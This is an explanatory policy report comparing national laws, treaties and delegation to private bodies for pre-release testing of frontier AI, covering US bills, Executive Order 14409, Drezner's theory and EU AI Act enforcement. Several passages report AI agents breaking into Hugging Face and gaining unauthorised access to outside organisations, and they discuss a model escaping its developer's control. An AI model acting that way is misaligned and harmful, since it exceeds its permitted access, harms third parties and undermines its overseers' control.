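# How governments choose between acting alone, negotiating treaties and delegating to private bodies in frontier AI governance

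## The three instruments and what it means to substitute one for another

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the few firms that build them. These models can write software, explain research and operate other programs, and some of those skills can be misused. For example, a model that finds flaws in its owner's code can also find them in a hospital's. US government testers check whether models can help with cyberattacks, biological weapons and chemical weapons, according to Tom's Hardware in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2026) points out in *Architecture Without an Architect* that a few companies in a few countries make many of the most important decisions (what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it).

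Other governments have a stake in those decisions because the harm can occur anywhere. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that during an internal evaluation, an autonomous agent running on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). A country without a frontier developer faces the same risk but has no developer to regulate. Countries that host developers also have reason to want common rules, because a firm that dislikes strict rules can look for a more permissive jurisdiction. Yet common rules have been slow to develop. Chesterman cites a 2024 United Nations count in which only seven countries had joined all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, and about a hundred had joined none.

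### One aim, three routes

A government might want someone other than the developer to test each new frontier model for dangerous capabilities before its release. It could start with a unilateral measure, meaning a law, control or order that one government adopts without another's agreement. The American AI Security Act, a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, is a fairly pure example. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the Commerce Department would write the regulations, and developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, access to each covered model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would then have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30, to look for capabilities that could enable serious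 cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The bill has not become law. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), found support in both parties for compulsory rules on frontier models but thought that divided government left the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

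Under the European Union's AI Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps a computer performs). Its developer must assess and mitigate that risk and report serious incidents. One weakness, according to Ansari (2026) in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, is that the EU relies on the computation figures that developers report and has no independent technical means of verifying them.

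The second route is an intergovernmental agreement, which may be binding (a treaty) or non-binding (a declaration or a dialogue). No treaty requires pre-release testing of frontier models, so any description of this route has to rely on proposals. Governments would agree which models to test, which capabilities to test for and which results should delay a release. Each government would write those terms into its own law, because a treaty would not bind developers directly. Somebody would then have to confirm that every party was doing the testing. Ansari's survey of proposals includes Belfield's for an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

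A treaty differs most from a national law in that last step. Ansari grades 20 hardware mechanisms for readiness and finds that the ones a treaty would need most, such as chips that count their own computation and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, are the least mature. He cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take four more years for enough chips to carry the feature. A national regulator, by contrast, can start with the billing records that cloud companies already keep. Chips that count their computation would also show only that a large training run had taken place. Testing for dangerous capabilities would still require access to the model, which a government might be reluctant to give foreign inspectors.

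The third instrument is delegation, in which a government assigns a governing task, such as writing rules or checking compliance, to a non-state body or endorses its doing so. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has circulated a draft federal bill that would delegate testing. According to the law firm Baker Botts, in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, regularly review each large developer and its models, and report any "imminent enumerated risk" within 72 hours. To stop a model, Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

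### Who writes, who checks, who punishes

The best way to tell which route a government has taken is to ask who writes the rule, who checks compliance and who can punish a breach. Labels like "voluntary framework" or "industry standard" are little help.

These questions help most in distinguishing delegation from self-regulation, which are easy to confuse because private bodies do much of the work in both. Self-regulation means rules that firms set for themselves without a government mandate. If a developer publishes a safety policy, runs its own tests and decides for itself whether it passed, the answer to the first two questions is the firm, and nobody outside can punish it for breaking the policy, although customers may leave. If a statute requires the same tests and names a registered evaluator to run them, the test procedure may be identical, but this is delegation because a government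 has handed over the task, can attach conditions to it and can take it back. Who drafted the text matters less, since Anthropic's bill would be US law if Congress passed it.

Many real measures combine features of more than one instrument, especially the main American one. President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Under the order, the director of the NSA uses a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities to determine when a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Federal agencies design a framework with developers, who may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developers also help to choose those partners. The order expressly rules out using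 these provisions to create any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement.

So the government sets the threshold and does the checking, but the developer decides whether to allow the check. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), warns that this leaves gaps if major developers decline, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short to find the risks. Outsiders cannot fully answer the first question because the White House finalised the framework in August but had still not published it when CBS News reported on it in September, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

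There is also an objection to the part the government does control. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch its errors. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as third-party assessors, while federal agencies keep the final decision. That would change the answer to the second question, moving the order some way toward delegation, but not the answers to the other two.

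Under the order's text, nobody punishes developers, though that is a bit too simple for a developer in the United States. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the same administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. Tom's Hardware reports that the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. A developer deciding whether to volunteer will presumably remember both episodes. By contrast, the AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill, puts its penalties in writing. According to Broadband Breakfast, it would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

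| Measure | Who writes the rule | Who checks | Who can punish a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act (bill) | Congress and the Commerce Department | The NSA | The federal government, which can hold up deployment |
| A testing treaty (hypothetical) | The governments that join | An international agency, or the parties themselves | The parties, mostly through national law |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Congress, working from a firm's draft | Registered outside evaluators | A federal judge, at Commerce's request |
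| Executive Order 14409 | The NSA for the threshold; agencies and developers for the framework | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | Nobody under the order itself |
| A developer's own safety policy | The developer | The developer | Nobody outside the developer |

### Substitutes and complements

Two instruments that serve the same aim are substitutes when a government uses one more because the other has become harder to use or unavailable. They are complements when one makes the other work better, so that their use rises together and an obstacle to one also holds back the other. The distinction comes from economics. When coffee gets more expensive, people buy more tea, which is a substitute, and fewer coffee filters, which are a complement.

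People disagree about whether outside auditors can replace government testing or only complement it. Gottheimer, in MeriTalk's account, accepts that developers can get useful help from outside testing organisations. But he doesn't think these organisations could take over the government's job, because they are too small and don't have the necessary security clearances, which makes them a complement at best. The Federation of American Scientists is more hopeful about its research centres, which already work under defence contracts and have secure facilities and technical staff, although it too would leave final decisions to federal agencies. If no private body can do the NSA's job, a government that fails to pass a testing law cannot get the same testing through delegation.

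National law can complement a treaty or substitute for one. Belfield's plan, as Ansari summarises it, combines domestic regulation, an international agency, an agreement on chips and a public-private partnership, and a failure of the international parts would probably weaken the rest. But national law would replace a treaty under an approach described in the literature review *International AI Institutions*, in which a government gives up on (or at least stops prioritising) international institutions, regulates at home and relies on the effects spilling over into other countries.

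The idea that governments substitute one instrument for another is an old one in international relations. Benjamin Most and Harvey Starr named it "foreign policy substitutability" in 1984, when they argued against studying wars, alliances or arms purchases one at a time. A government that fears its neighbour may buy weapons, look for an ally or offer concessions, so one aim can produce quite different policies. Governments can also adopt the same policy for different reasons, as when two sign an alliance, one out of fear and the other to keep a hold on its partner. A researcher who counts only alliances will miss the government that bought weapons, and will wrongly assume that the two signatories have the same aim.

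Counting AI treaties invites the first of these mistakes, because it misses what governments have done by other means. No treaty requires pre-release testing, but the EU has put duties on developers by law, and Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before deployment by agreement with developers, with no statutory basis, as Ansari notes. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also lacks permanent legal standing. It had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, when its voluntary agreements came to cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Tom's Hardware.

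However, not everyone who favours testing wants it for the same reason. Executive Order 14409 gives agencies and selected companies a chance to repair their own systems before attackers get hold of a model, and a government could want that without wanting to restrain the developer. When Trump issued the order, OpenAI called for mandatory pre-release testing by CAISI. *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*, published in The Decoder, says that safety concerns and business interests probably both played a part, since compulsory reviews would favour large, well-funded companies and might shut Chinese open models out of the American market. If Congress passed a testing law mainly to shut out those models, the law would be trade policy, and it would be odd to count it as a substitute for a failed safety treaty.

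Substitution is harder to demonstrate than to define. In *Substitutability in Foreign Policy*, Starr (2000) treated designing research to show both that substitutability exists and that it affects what governments choose as one of his two main problems. Part of the difficulty is that an option a government considered and dropped may leave little trace. *Foreign policy substitutability and internal economic problems in enduring rivalries* suggests that researchers either specify their models better or use multinomial logit, a statistical technique that estimates the probability of each of several options at once. The article applies this to states in long rivalries, which may respond to a worsening economy by escalating the conflict or by taking some other course. Unlike these rivalries, which provide many cases over many years, frontier AI provides only a handful of governments and about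 three years, so the evidence has to come from the order of events and the reasons officials gave.

To claim substitution, one therefore has to show that the government's aim stayed the same, that one route became harder, and that the government used another route more because of it. The causal link matters most, as the American order shows. According to Tom's Hardware, the administration was reportedly considering a mandatory pre-release review in early May 2026, with Anthropic's Mythos model as the catalyst. A month later, Trump signed a voluntary framework. At first sight, a voluntary measure replaced a compulsory one.

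But it isn't clear that the compulsory route had become harder. The administration may never have wanted it much. In the order's opening section, published in the Federal Register, it refuses to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". Voluntary testing was also already growing before the order, under agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic dating from 2024, and alarm over Mythos could have increased every kind of testing. If negotiations on a testing treaty had collapsed that spring, the growth in voluntary testing would have looked like a response to the collapse, even though it would have happened without it.

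## How a government compares the three routes

Nobody can observe what the American government would have done if another route had stayed open, so observation alone can't show whether voluntary testing grew because that route closed. A theory of how governments choose can partly answer the question, as long as it makes a definite prediction about what happens when talks fail.

Daniel Drezner, a political scientist at Tufts University, has a theory of this kind, though it predates frontier AI and rests on cases such as the internet, banking and genetically modified food. In *The Global Governance of the Internet* (2004), he argued against scholars who thought that governments were losing control to markets, campaigners and international organisations. He extended the argument in a book, *All Politics Is Global* (2007). Its opening chapter, *Bringing the Great Powers Back In*, makes the main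 claim that global governance works when the great powers agree on a rule and is fragmented or ineffective when they disagree. Drezner defines a great power as a government whose domestic market is so large that it makes rules that smaller countries follow.

### Two governments, two standards

*Why Global Platform Governance is a Sham* (Drezner, 2022), a memo on social media regulation, restates the theory. It starts with a game that economists call the "battle of the sexes". A couple are planning a holiday, and one prefers the beach while the other prefers the mountains, but both would rather go together than apart. Governments with different regulations are in a similar position. Each would gain from a common standard, but each would like it to be the one it already has.

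Suppose governments A and B each have their own test for dangerous AI capabilities. With a common test, developers would run it once and each government could use the other's results, a benefit worth 4 to each government. The government that switches has to rewrite its rules and retrain its evaluators. This adjustment cost (what a country loses by changing its own rules to match an agreed standard) is 2. Drezner describes the game in words, so these numbers are only an illustration. Each cell gives A's result first and B's second.

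| | B keeps its own test | B adopts A's test |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its own test** | 0, 0 | 4, 2 |
| **A adopts B's test** | 2, 4 | −2, −2 |

If A is certain to keep its test, B does better by switching (2) than by holding out (0), and the same is true for A if B is certain to keep its test. So there are two stable agreements, and the two governments rank them in opposite order. This gives each government a reason to write its rules first. But if both write their rules and then wait for the other to give way, they end up in the top left cell with nothing, even though either agreement would have been better for both.

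If the adjustment cost rises from 2 to 6, the government that switches gets 4 − 6 = −2, which is worse than no agreement, so both keep their own tests whatever the other does. Drezner's example is the electrical socket. Travellers would benefit from a single design, but countries built their grids long ago, and rewiring one would cost far more than the occasional adapter. He thinks this is the most important correction to the simple game, because it assumes that any agreement leaves everyone better off.

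In some of these cases, a payment could still leave both governments better off. At an adjustment cost of 6, the government that keeps its test gains 4 and the other loses 2, so a transfer of 3 would leave each ahead by 1. Once the adjustment cost passes 8, there is no combined gain to share, so no payment can help.

Treaty talks can stall because both sides are holding out for better terms, or because adjustment costs are too high for any deal to be worth having. A government deciding whether to give up on a treaty would want to know which it faces, because a holdout can end quickly if one side gives way, while talks blocked by adjustment costs will stay stuck until something changes at home. The two are hard to tell apart from outside, since in both cases officials keep meeting and nobody signs.

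The size of a government's market affects whether other countries adopt its rules. Multinational firms like to follow one set of rules everywhere and, according to Drezner, tend to adopt those of their largest market, which spreads them to other countries. Standards elsewhere can rise if the government of a dominant market prefers strict rules, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the "Brussels effect", or fall if it prefers light regulation. When no market dominates, governments have to bargain.

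Frontier AI complicates this a bit because a government can have leverage over developers in two ways: they may want to reach its customers, or they may be located on its territory. A large market gives a government influence over the models that firms sell there, but less over a model that a foreign firm has so far used only internally. Internal use can still affect outsiders, as when an agent running inside OpenAI's own evaluation broke into Hugging Face.

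In an online debate collected in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, Drezner uses an idea from the economist Albert Hirschman to explain where adjustment costs come from. People who can easily leave an industry will do so when the rules turn against them. Those who can't, such as farmers with land, turn to politics instead and make it politically harder for a government to change the rules. Drezner therefore expects agreement to be hardest in old, immobile sectors.

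By that reasoning, frontier AI should be a fairly easy case, since the industry is young and its engineers and capital can move. But the theory counts mainly economic costs. Executive Order 14409 makes a classified benchmark part of the American test, so a shared test might require the United States to reveal how it measures a model's cyber capabilities. That could be a major obstacle even if no industry lobbied against the test. According to Drezner's memo, regulating social media also became much harder politically over time, because the dominant platforms gained lobbying power as they grew.

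### Four outcomes

In Drezner's theory, there are four possible outcomes, which depend first on whether the great powers agree and then on how the other governments align.

| Great powers | Other governments | Outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Mostly go along | Harmonized standards | Technical management of the internet |
| Agree | Resist | Club standards | Rules against money laundering |
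| Disagree | Split into camps behind them | Rival standards | Genetically modified food |
| Disagree | Disagree widely among themselves | Sham standards | Online content |

Power is most visible in the club outcome. After the financial crises of the 1990s, the United States and the European Union both wanted stricter financial regulation, but developing countries faced high costs in meeting it. According to Drezner in Cato Unbound, the two powers avoided organisations where developing countries could block them and wrote the standards in smaller bodies such as the Financial Stability Forum. The members of such a club then persuade or coerce other countries to adopt its standards.

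American and European rules on genetically modified food differed from the start, and farmers, biotechnology firms and consumer groups on each side had too much at stake to accept a change. Each power promoted its own rules in friendly organisations. Neither persuaded the other, and the rest of the world split between the two sets of rules.

A sham standard is a global rule with no enforcement that governments sign and then largely ignore. Drezner predicted this outcome for online content in 2007, and in the 2022 memo he thought the case for his prediction had become stronger. China had become a third great power, and its definition of harmful content, which includes "smearing national heroes and martyrs", is far wider than anything in American or European law. He considered whether China and the richer democracies might each lead a camp, which would produce rival standards instead of a sham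 one. He doubted this because America's allies had stopped trusting it after Edward Snowden's 2013 revelations about surveillance, and China's aggressive diplomacy had put off even autocratic governments.

Drezner expects private bodies to share the work when the great powers agree. If most governments want the same thing, it hardly matters who administers it, so the work is usually split between private bodies and international organisations that every country can join. If the great powers disagree, he expects each government to use national rules, alongside an empty standard in the sham case.

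If Drezner is right, a breakdown in talks on testing between the United States, the EU and China should lead to more national law and perhaps a declaration, while delegation should be a sign that the governments have settled their main differences. This is nearly the opposite of the claim that stalled talks push governments toward AI firms.

Drezner does allow for one kind of private activity after a breakdown. In the chapter that grew out of the memo, he notes that some platforms increased their self-regulation to head off government intervention. But those firms acted on their own initiative, not on a task a government gave them, so counting this as delegation would overstate the support for the claim about stalled talks.

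Still, Drezner writes in Cato Unbound that global governance structures are "substitutable", and that great powers can delegate to private bodies, create strong international regimes, set up rival ones or act unilaterally, depending on what gets them the result they want. But his theory makes delegation unlikely after talks fail, because he doubts that private rules are effective. Companies can choose which voluntary codes to follow, and he expected nearly all such efforts to be a "poor substitute" for agreement among the great powers.

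Ann Florini, a governance scholar in the same debate, objected that Drezner takes what a government wants as given, although firms and campaigners shape it. Her example was the global agreement on intellectual property, which a handful of large American corporations pressed first on US trade negotiators and then, through their European counterparts, on European governments. This objection seems right and relevant to AI, where one developer has already drafted a federal bill. If firms help decide what their government wants from a treaty, they also help decide how high its adjustment costs are. The firms' lobbying could then cause both stalled talks and delegation, without either causing the other.

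The book tests the theory on four policy areas, one of which (patents on life-saving drugs) Drezner himself describes as a possible exception. A review published by the Carnegie Council points out that the conditions he describes had existed for only 20 or 30 years, which makes large statistical tests difficult, and that adding more actors would make the model much more complicated. AI adds at least one actor, because his cases had two great powers and any global rule now needs China as well.

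### Mueller's objection

The most damaging criticism came from Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, on the Internet Governance Project's blog. He estimated that Drezner's theory works about 75 to 80 percent of the time, but said it fails for the internet, where Drezner found that the great powers delegated to private bodies. The main one is ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, which manages the internet's system of domain names and numerical addresses.

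Drezner presents ICANN as the product of agreement between the United States and the European Union, but Mueller argues that the United States acted unilaterally. The US government had contracts that gave it control over the organisations running the top level of the address system, so it could hand the job to a private corporation more or less regardless of what other governments thought. The Europeans got a few minor concessions and went along because they had no real choice. The Internet Society, a non-governmental group, had at least as much influence as the EU, because it persuaded American officials to leave the main policy decisions to the new corporation.

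Europe later openly criticized American control of the internet's address system. Mueller argues that, under Drezner's theory, this split between the great powers should have produced rival standards, with the EU building its own system, but the EU never did. He makes a similar point about TCP/IP, the protocols that carry internet traffic. European governments opposed them, and the American government was divided, with the Commerce Department promoting a competitor. But researchers and companies adopted TCP/IP, and it became the single global standard.

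Drezner does not answer the point about ICANN in his reply, *Is the EU Special?* (2007), which mostly avoids internet governance. He defends treating the EU as a great power on the grounds that nothing else like it exists. He accepts that campaigners sometimes put an issue on the agenda, but thinks governments can wait until attention fades and then weaken their promises. He also thinks campaigners put less pressure on governments than companies with large investments at risk do, because governments respond to political pressure mainly when it also signals economic losses.

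Drezner could answer part of that point. In the game above, the government that adopts the other's test gets 2. It would have preferred 4 and may complain for years, but it won't walk away and take 0. Europe likewise stayed in an arrangement whose terms it disliked, because splitting the internet's address system would have been very damaging. But "agreement" then covers both enthusiasm and grudging acceptance, and a researcher could end up counting any arrangement that survives as an agreement.

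Mueller's claim about who started ICANN is harder to answer. If one government can delegate alone because it controls something everyone else needs, delegation requires neither agreement among the great powers nor failed talks. Mueller writes elsewhere that the Americans intended privatisation to avoid intergovernmental treaties, so they may have preferred not to negotiate at all. He also sees lessons for AI in the episode, according to Georgia Tech, where he now teaches.

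### Firms as points of control

Mueller's argument depends on the US government having a hold over the organisations that ran the address system. *Regulating Information Flows* (Farrell 2006) made this kind of hold part of a general explanation of when governments use private actors as proxy regulators, which are firms that enforce a rule on others on the government's behalf. Henry Farrell, also a political scientist, argued that this depends on what the government wants and whether there is a "point of control", a special kind of private actor through which it can get that result. In online gambling, one of his three cases, a government may be unable to reach a casino on a distant island, but it can act through the banks at home that process the bets.

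Without a point of control, a government that wants to delegate may have nobody useful to delegate to. Farrell describes his case studies, which also cover privacy and the taxation of online sales, as an initial plausibility probe. They show that the idea is reasonable, but not how often it holds. He attributes the growing use of proxies to interdependence between jurisdictions, not to failed negotiations.

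In frontier AI, a government seems to have two candidates for delegated checks: the cloud companies, whose billing records can reveal large training runs, and the developers themselves. The government needs the developers to test what a model can do, but a developer would be checking itself, whereas a bank that blocks a gambling payment is checking someone else.

Delegation makes supervision harder. Drezner's memo suggests this is because large platforms pay far more than governments and so employ most of the people who understand the technology. He cites political science models in which regulation moves closer to what firms want as an industry becomes more complex. This affects national regulators too, but a government that delegates has even less direct knowledge of what is happening. The result is agency slack, the gap between what a government wanted from the body it delegated to and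 what that body does.

### Binding and non-binding agreements

Governments that negotiate can also choose how binding to make an agreement. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal set out this choice in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000). They define hard law as precise, legally binding obligations with a third party to interpret them, and soft law as arrangements that relax one or more of these features. Hard law makes promises more credible, but governments give up some freedom of action, which political scientists call a sovereignty cost, and have to settle difficult details before signing. Soft law is easier to agree on and easier to revise when nobody yet knows how a problem will develop, but governments face weaker consequences for breaking it.

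Governments have increasingly chosen informal arrangements. *The Supply of Informal International Governance* (2021) counts 27 informal intergovernmental organisations in 1990 and more than 140 three decades later, while formal ones rose only from 320 to 340. The chapter attributes part of the growth to governments wanting speed and flexibility, and part to cheaper communication, which lets leaders and specialist officials deal with each other directly instead of through a permanent headquarters.

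Informal arrangements can supplement treaties as well as replace them. In nuclear policy, the Proliferation Security Initiative, an informal arrangement against trafficking in weapons of mass destruction, supplements the binding Non-Proliferation Treaty. Similarly, a non-binding declaration on AI could be what remains of a failed treaty or a useful addition to a working one, and it may be impossible to tell which from the text alone. If a treaty on testing became unlikely, a government might well try a softer agreement before turning to firms.

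### A worked example

The drawbacks discussed so far are easier to compare on a single scale. The following example and its numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose a government wants every frontier model tested before release. Removing all the risk that testing could remove is worth 100, and doing nothing is worth 0.

If a government acts alone, the result is 100*a* − *c*, where *a* is the share of frontier AI development that its law covers and *c* is the competitive loss when the country's developers face rules that foreign rivals do not. If the law covers half of development and the loss is 25, the result is 50 − 25 = 25.

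A treaty is worth *p*(100*t* − *d*) − *k*, where *p* is the chance that talks produce an agreement, *t* is the share of development that complies with it, *d* is the adjustment cost and *k* is the negotiating cost. The adjustment cost is multiplied by *p* because it arises only if the governments agree, whereas the negotiating cost arises either way. With *p* = 0.6, *t* = 0.9, *d* = 20 and *k* = 5, the treaty is worth 0.6 × 70 − 5 = 37.

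Delegation is worth 100*nq* − *m*, where *n* is the share of development that the private arrangement covers, *q* is the share of the promised testing that it delivers, and *m* is the cost of monitoring it. A shortfall in *q* is called agency slack. If the arrangement covers 80 percent of development but delivers half the promised testing, and monitoring costs 10, delegation is worth 40 − 10 = 30.

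| Route | Formula | Invented values | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting alone | 100*a* − *c* | *a* = 0.5, *c* = 25 | 25 |
| Treaty | *p*(100*t* − *d*) − *k* | *p* = 0.6, *t* = 0.9, *d* = 20, *k* = 5 | 37 |
| Delegation | 100*nq* − *m* | *n* = 0.8, *q* = 0.5, *m* = 10 | 30 |

When the talks stall, the government lowers its estimate of *p* from 0.6 to 0.2. The treaty route is now worth 0.2 × 70 − 5 = 9, so delegation, still worth 30, becomes the best choice. The two routes are equal when 70*p* − 5 = 30, or *p* = 0.5. The government therefore turns to firms if it thinks an agreement is less likely than not, which is the stalled-talks claim in its simplest form.

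The result depends on delegation being the second-best option, and here it is only slightly better than acting alone. Acting alone overtakes it once 100*a* − 25 exceeds 30, which happens when the law covers more than 55 percent of development. With coverage of 60 percent, acting alone would be worth 35. The government would still begin with the treaty, worth 37, but would pass a law when the talks stalled, as Drezner predicts. A government with a large market or many developers on its territory is more likely to have coverage this high than one with neither, so after the same breakdown in talks, one government could pass a law while another delegates.

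A government can apply the same formula to a softer agreement. Suppose a declaration has a 90 percent chance of success, covers 30 percent of development in practice, requires an adjustment of 5 and costs 2 to negotiate. It is worth 0.9 × (30 − 5) − 2 = 20.5. That is well below the treaty's value when its prospects were good, but more than twice its value after the stall. Even a government that had turned to firms for the testing would therefore have good reason to keep negotiating declarations.

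A government may also turn to firms when treaty talks have not stalled. If the chance of agreement, *p*, stays at 0.6 but the adjustment cost rises from 20 to 35, perhaps because a shared test turns out to require classified information, the treaty's value falls to 0.6 × 55 − 5 = 28, just below that of delegation. In practice, the adjustment cost and the chance of agreement would probably change together, since a government that faces a higher adjustment cost is also less likely to sign.

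A bigger problem with the example is that it makes the government choose permanently between negotiating and delegating, so it ends up with −5 if the talks fail. A real government could still delegate after they fail. The treaty route is then worth 70*p* + 30(1 − *p*) − 5, because the government gets 70 if the talks succeed and delegation's 30 if they fail, minus 5 for negotiating in either case. At *p* = 0.2 this is 14 + 24 − 5 = 33, which is more than the 30 from delegating straight away.

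So the government should keep negotiating, even though its chance of success is only 0.2. Success would improve its position by 40 (from 30 to 70) and an attempt subtracts 5, so trying is worthwhile whenever the chance of success, *p*, exceeds 5/40, or 0.125. The fallback has lowered this break-even point from 0.5, so a stall that pushed *p* down to 0.2 would have ended negotiations only in the first version.

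This government will still delegate in most cases, because the talks will have failed. The private arrangement then takes the place of the treaty, but the government did not have to stop negotiating to get it. It might even delegate on the first day and negotiate at the same time, ready to replace the private arrangement with a treaty later. The sum would then be 30 + 40*p* − 5, which is the same formula rearranged. In that case delegation would come before the breakdown, so the breakdown could not have caused it.

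Waiting for a treaty can change which route is better. Suppose the government has to finish the talks before it can delegate, and untested models do damage worth *w* in the meantime. At *p* = 0.2 the treaty route is worth 33 − *w*, so immediate delegation is better if *w* is more than 3. The break-even chance becomes (5 + *w*)/40. With *w* = 15 it is 0.5, the same as if the government had no fallback. Damage of that size is plausible, because frontier developers release new models every few months and treaties usually take years.

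A government therefore has reason to abandon stalled talks only if agreement is too unlikely to justify another round, if it can't negotiate and delegate at the same time, or if waiting would do harm. It may be unable to do both because, for example, its ministry has only a few people who understand model testing and enough work for twice as many. Delegation could also make a treaty less likely. If handing the task to firms reduced the chance of a treaty from 0.2 to 0.1, doing both would be worth 30 + 4 − 5 = 29, slightly less than the 30 from delegating alone.

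Mueller argued that private companies had invested in ICANN's procedures and would have left if Washington had started overruling the results, which made it harder for the US government to move internet governance elsewhere. A government that delegates AI testing as a stopgap may likewise find, when treaty talks revive, that its developers and evaluators have built their businesses around the arrangement.

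## Acting alone: national laws, export controls and access restrictions

A government that acts alone doesn't have to wait for other governments or trust firms to check themselves, but it can use only the leverage it already has. It may be able to keep a developer out of its market, withhold the chips that developers train models on, or cut off users' access to a model. How much it achieves depends largely on how much frontier development it can affect in these ways.

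### Market access: the EU AI Act

Most frontier developers are American, so the European Union's leverage over them comes from their customers in the EU. Under *Article 2*, the EU AI Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. The European Commission counts even a free release as placing a model on the market. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that an open licence does not exempt a model that poses systemic risk.

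Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Its AI Office begins with informal talks about compliance, which the Commission calls its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. If the talks are not enough, the office can formally request information and then demand access to the model to run its own evaluation. Under *Article 93* of the AI Act, the Commission can then ask a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, restrict sales of the model in the EU, or withdraw it. If the developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the case.

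*Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage applies once turnover passes €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The maximum fines are higher for practices the Act bans outright. Since 2 December 2026, a company that sells AI systems for making sexual images of people without their consent has faced fines of up to 7 percent of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

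The AI Office used its new powers within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One asked developers about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in the informal talks. Arab48 reports that Chinese companies also received requests.

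Over the summer, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies had volunteered documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. On 6 November, the Commission sent the two companies more questions about the incidents. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

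Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) says that the EU is "investigating" the two companies. This may slightly overstate the case, because Virkkunen said weeks later that requests for information always come first and that investigations were also possible. As far as public reports show, the Commission had only asked questions by early December.

It may not be able to go much further in these cases. Article 2 exempts "research, testing or development activity" on a model before its release, and the Hugging Face attack happened during an internal evaluation. Lawyers cited by Constantin think this puts the incidents outside the Act. One possible reply is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, although an agent escaping from a closed test does not obviously count as that. The exemption would also be harder to invoke for a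 model already on sale. Developers must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so at least one duty can begin before release. Virkkunen, in Arab48's account, maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. The lawyers' reading seems to fit the exemption's wording better, at least for an unreleased model in a closed test. If they are right, the Act does not cover the setting in which some of the most worrying incidents have occurred.

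The AI Office also has few people to check what developers say. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the policy group Pour Demain that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Pour Demain also signed an open letter in November arguing that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations and that the EU should build the capacity to verify them, as summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

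### When firms apply one rule everywhere

The AI Act will reach beyond the European market if firms decide to follow it worldwide. Anu Bradford, who named the Brussels effect, argues that this happens when a large market has a capable regulator and a preference for strict rules, when the target of the rule can't move away, and when a firm can't easily make separate versions of its product. The European market is large, and its consumers will not move to escape the Act. The regulator's capacity is more doubtful, and whether firms can easily make separate versions depends on the rule.

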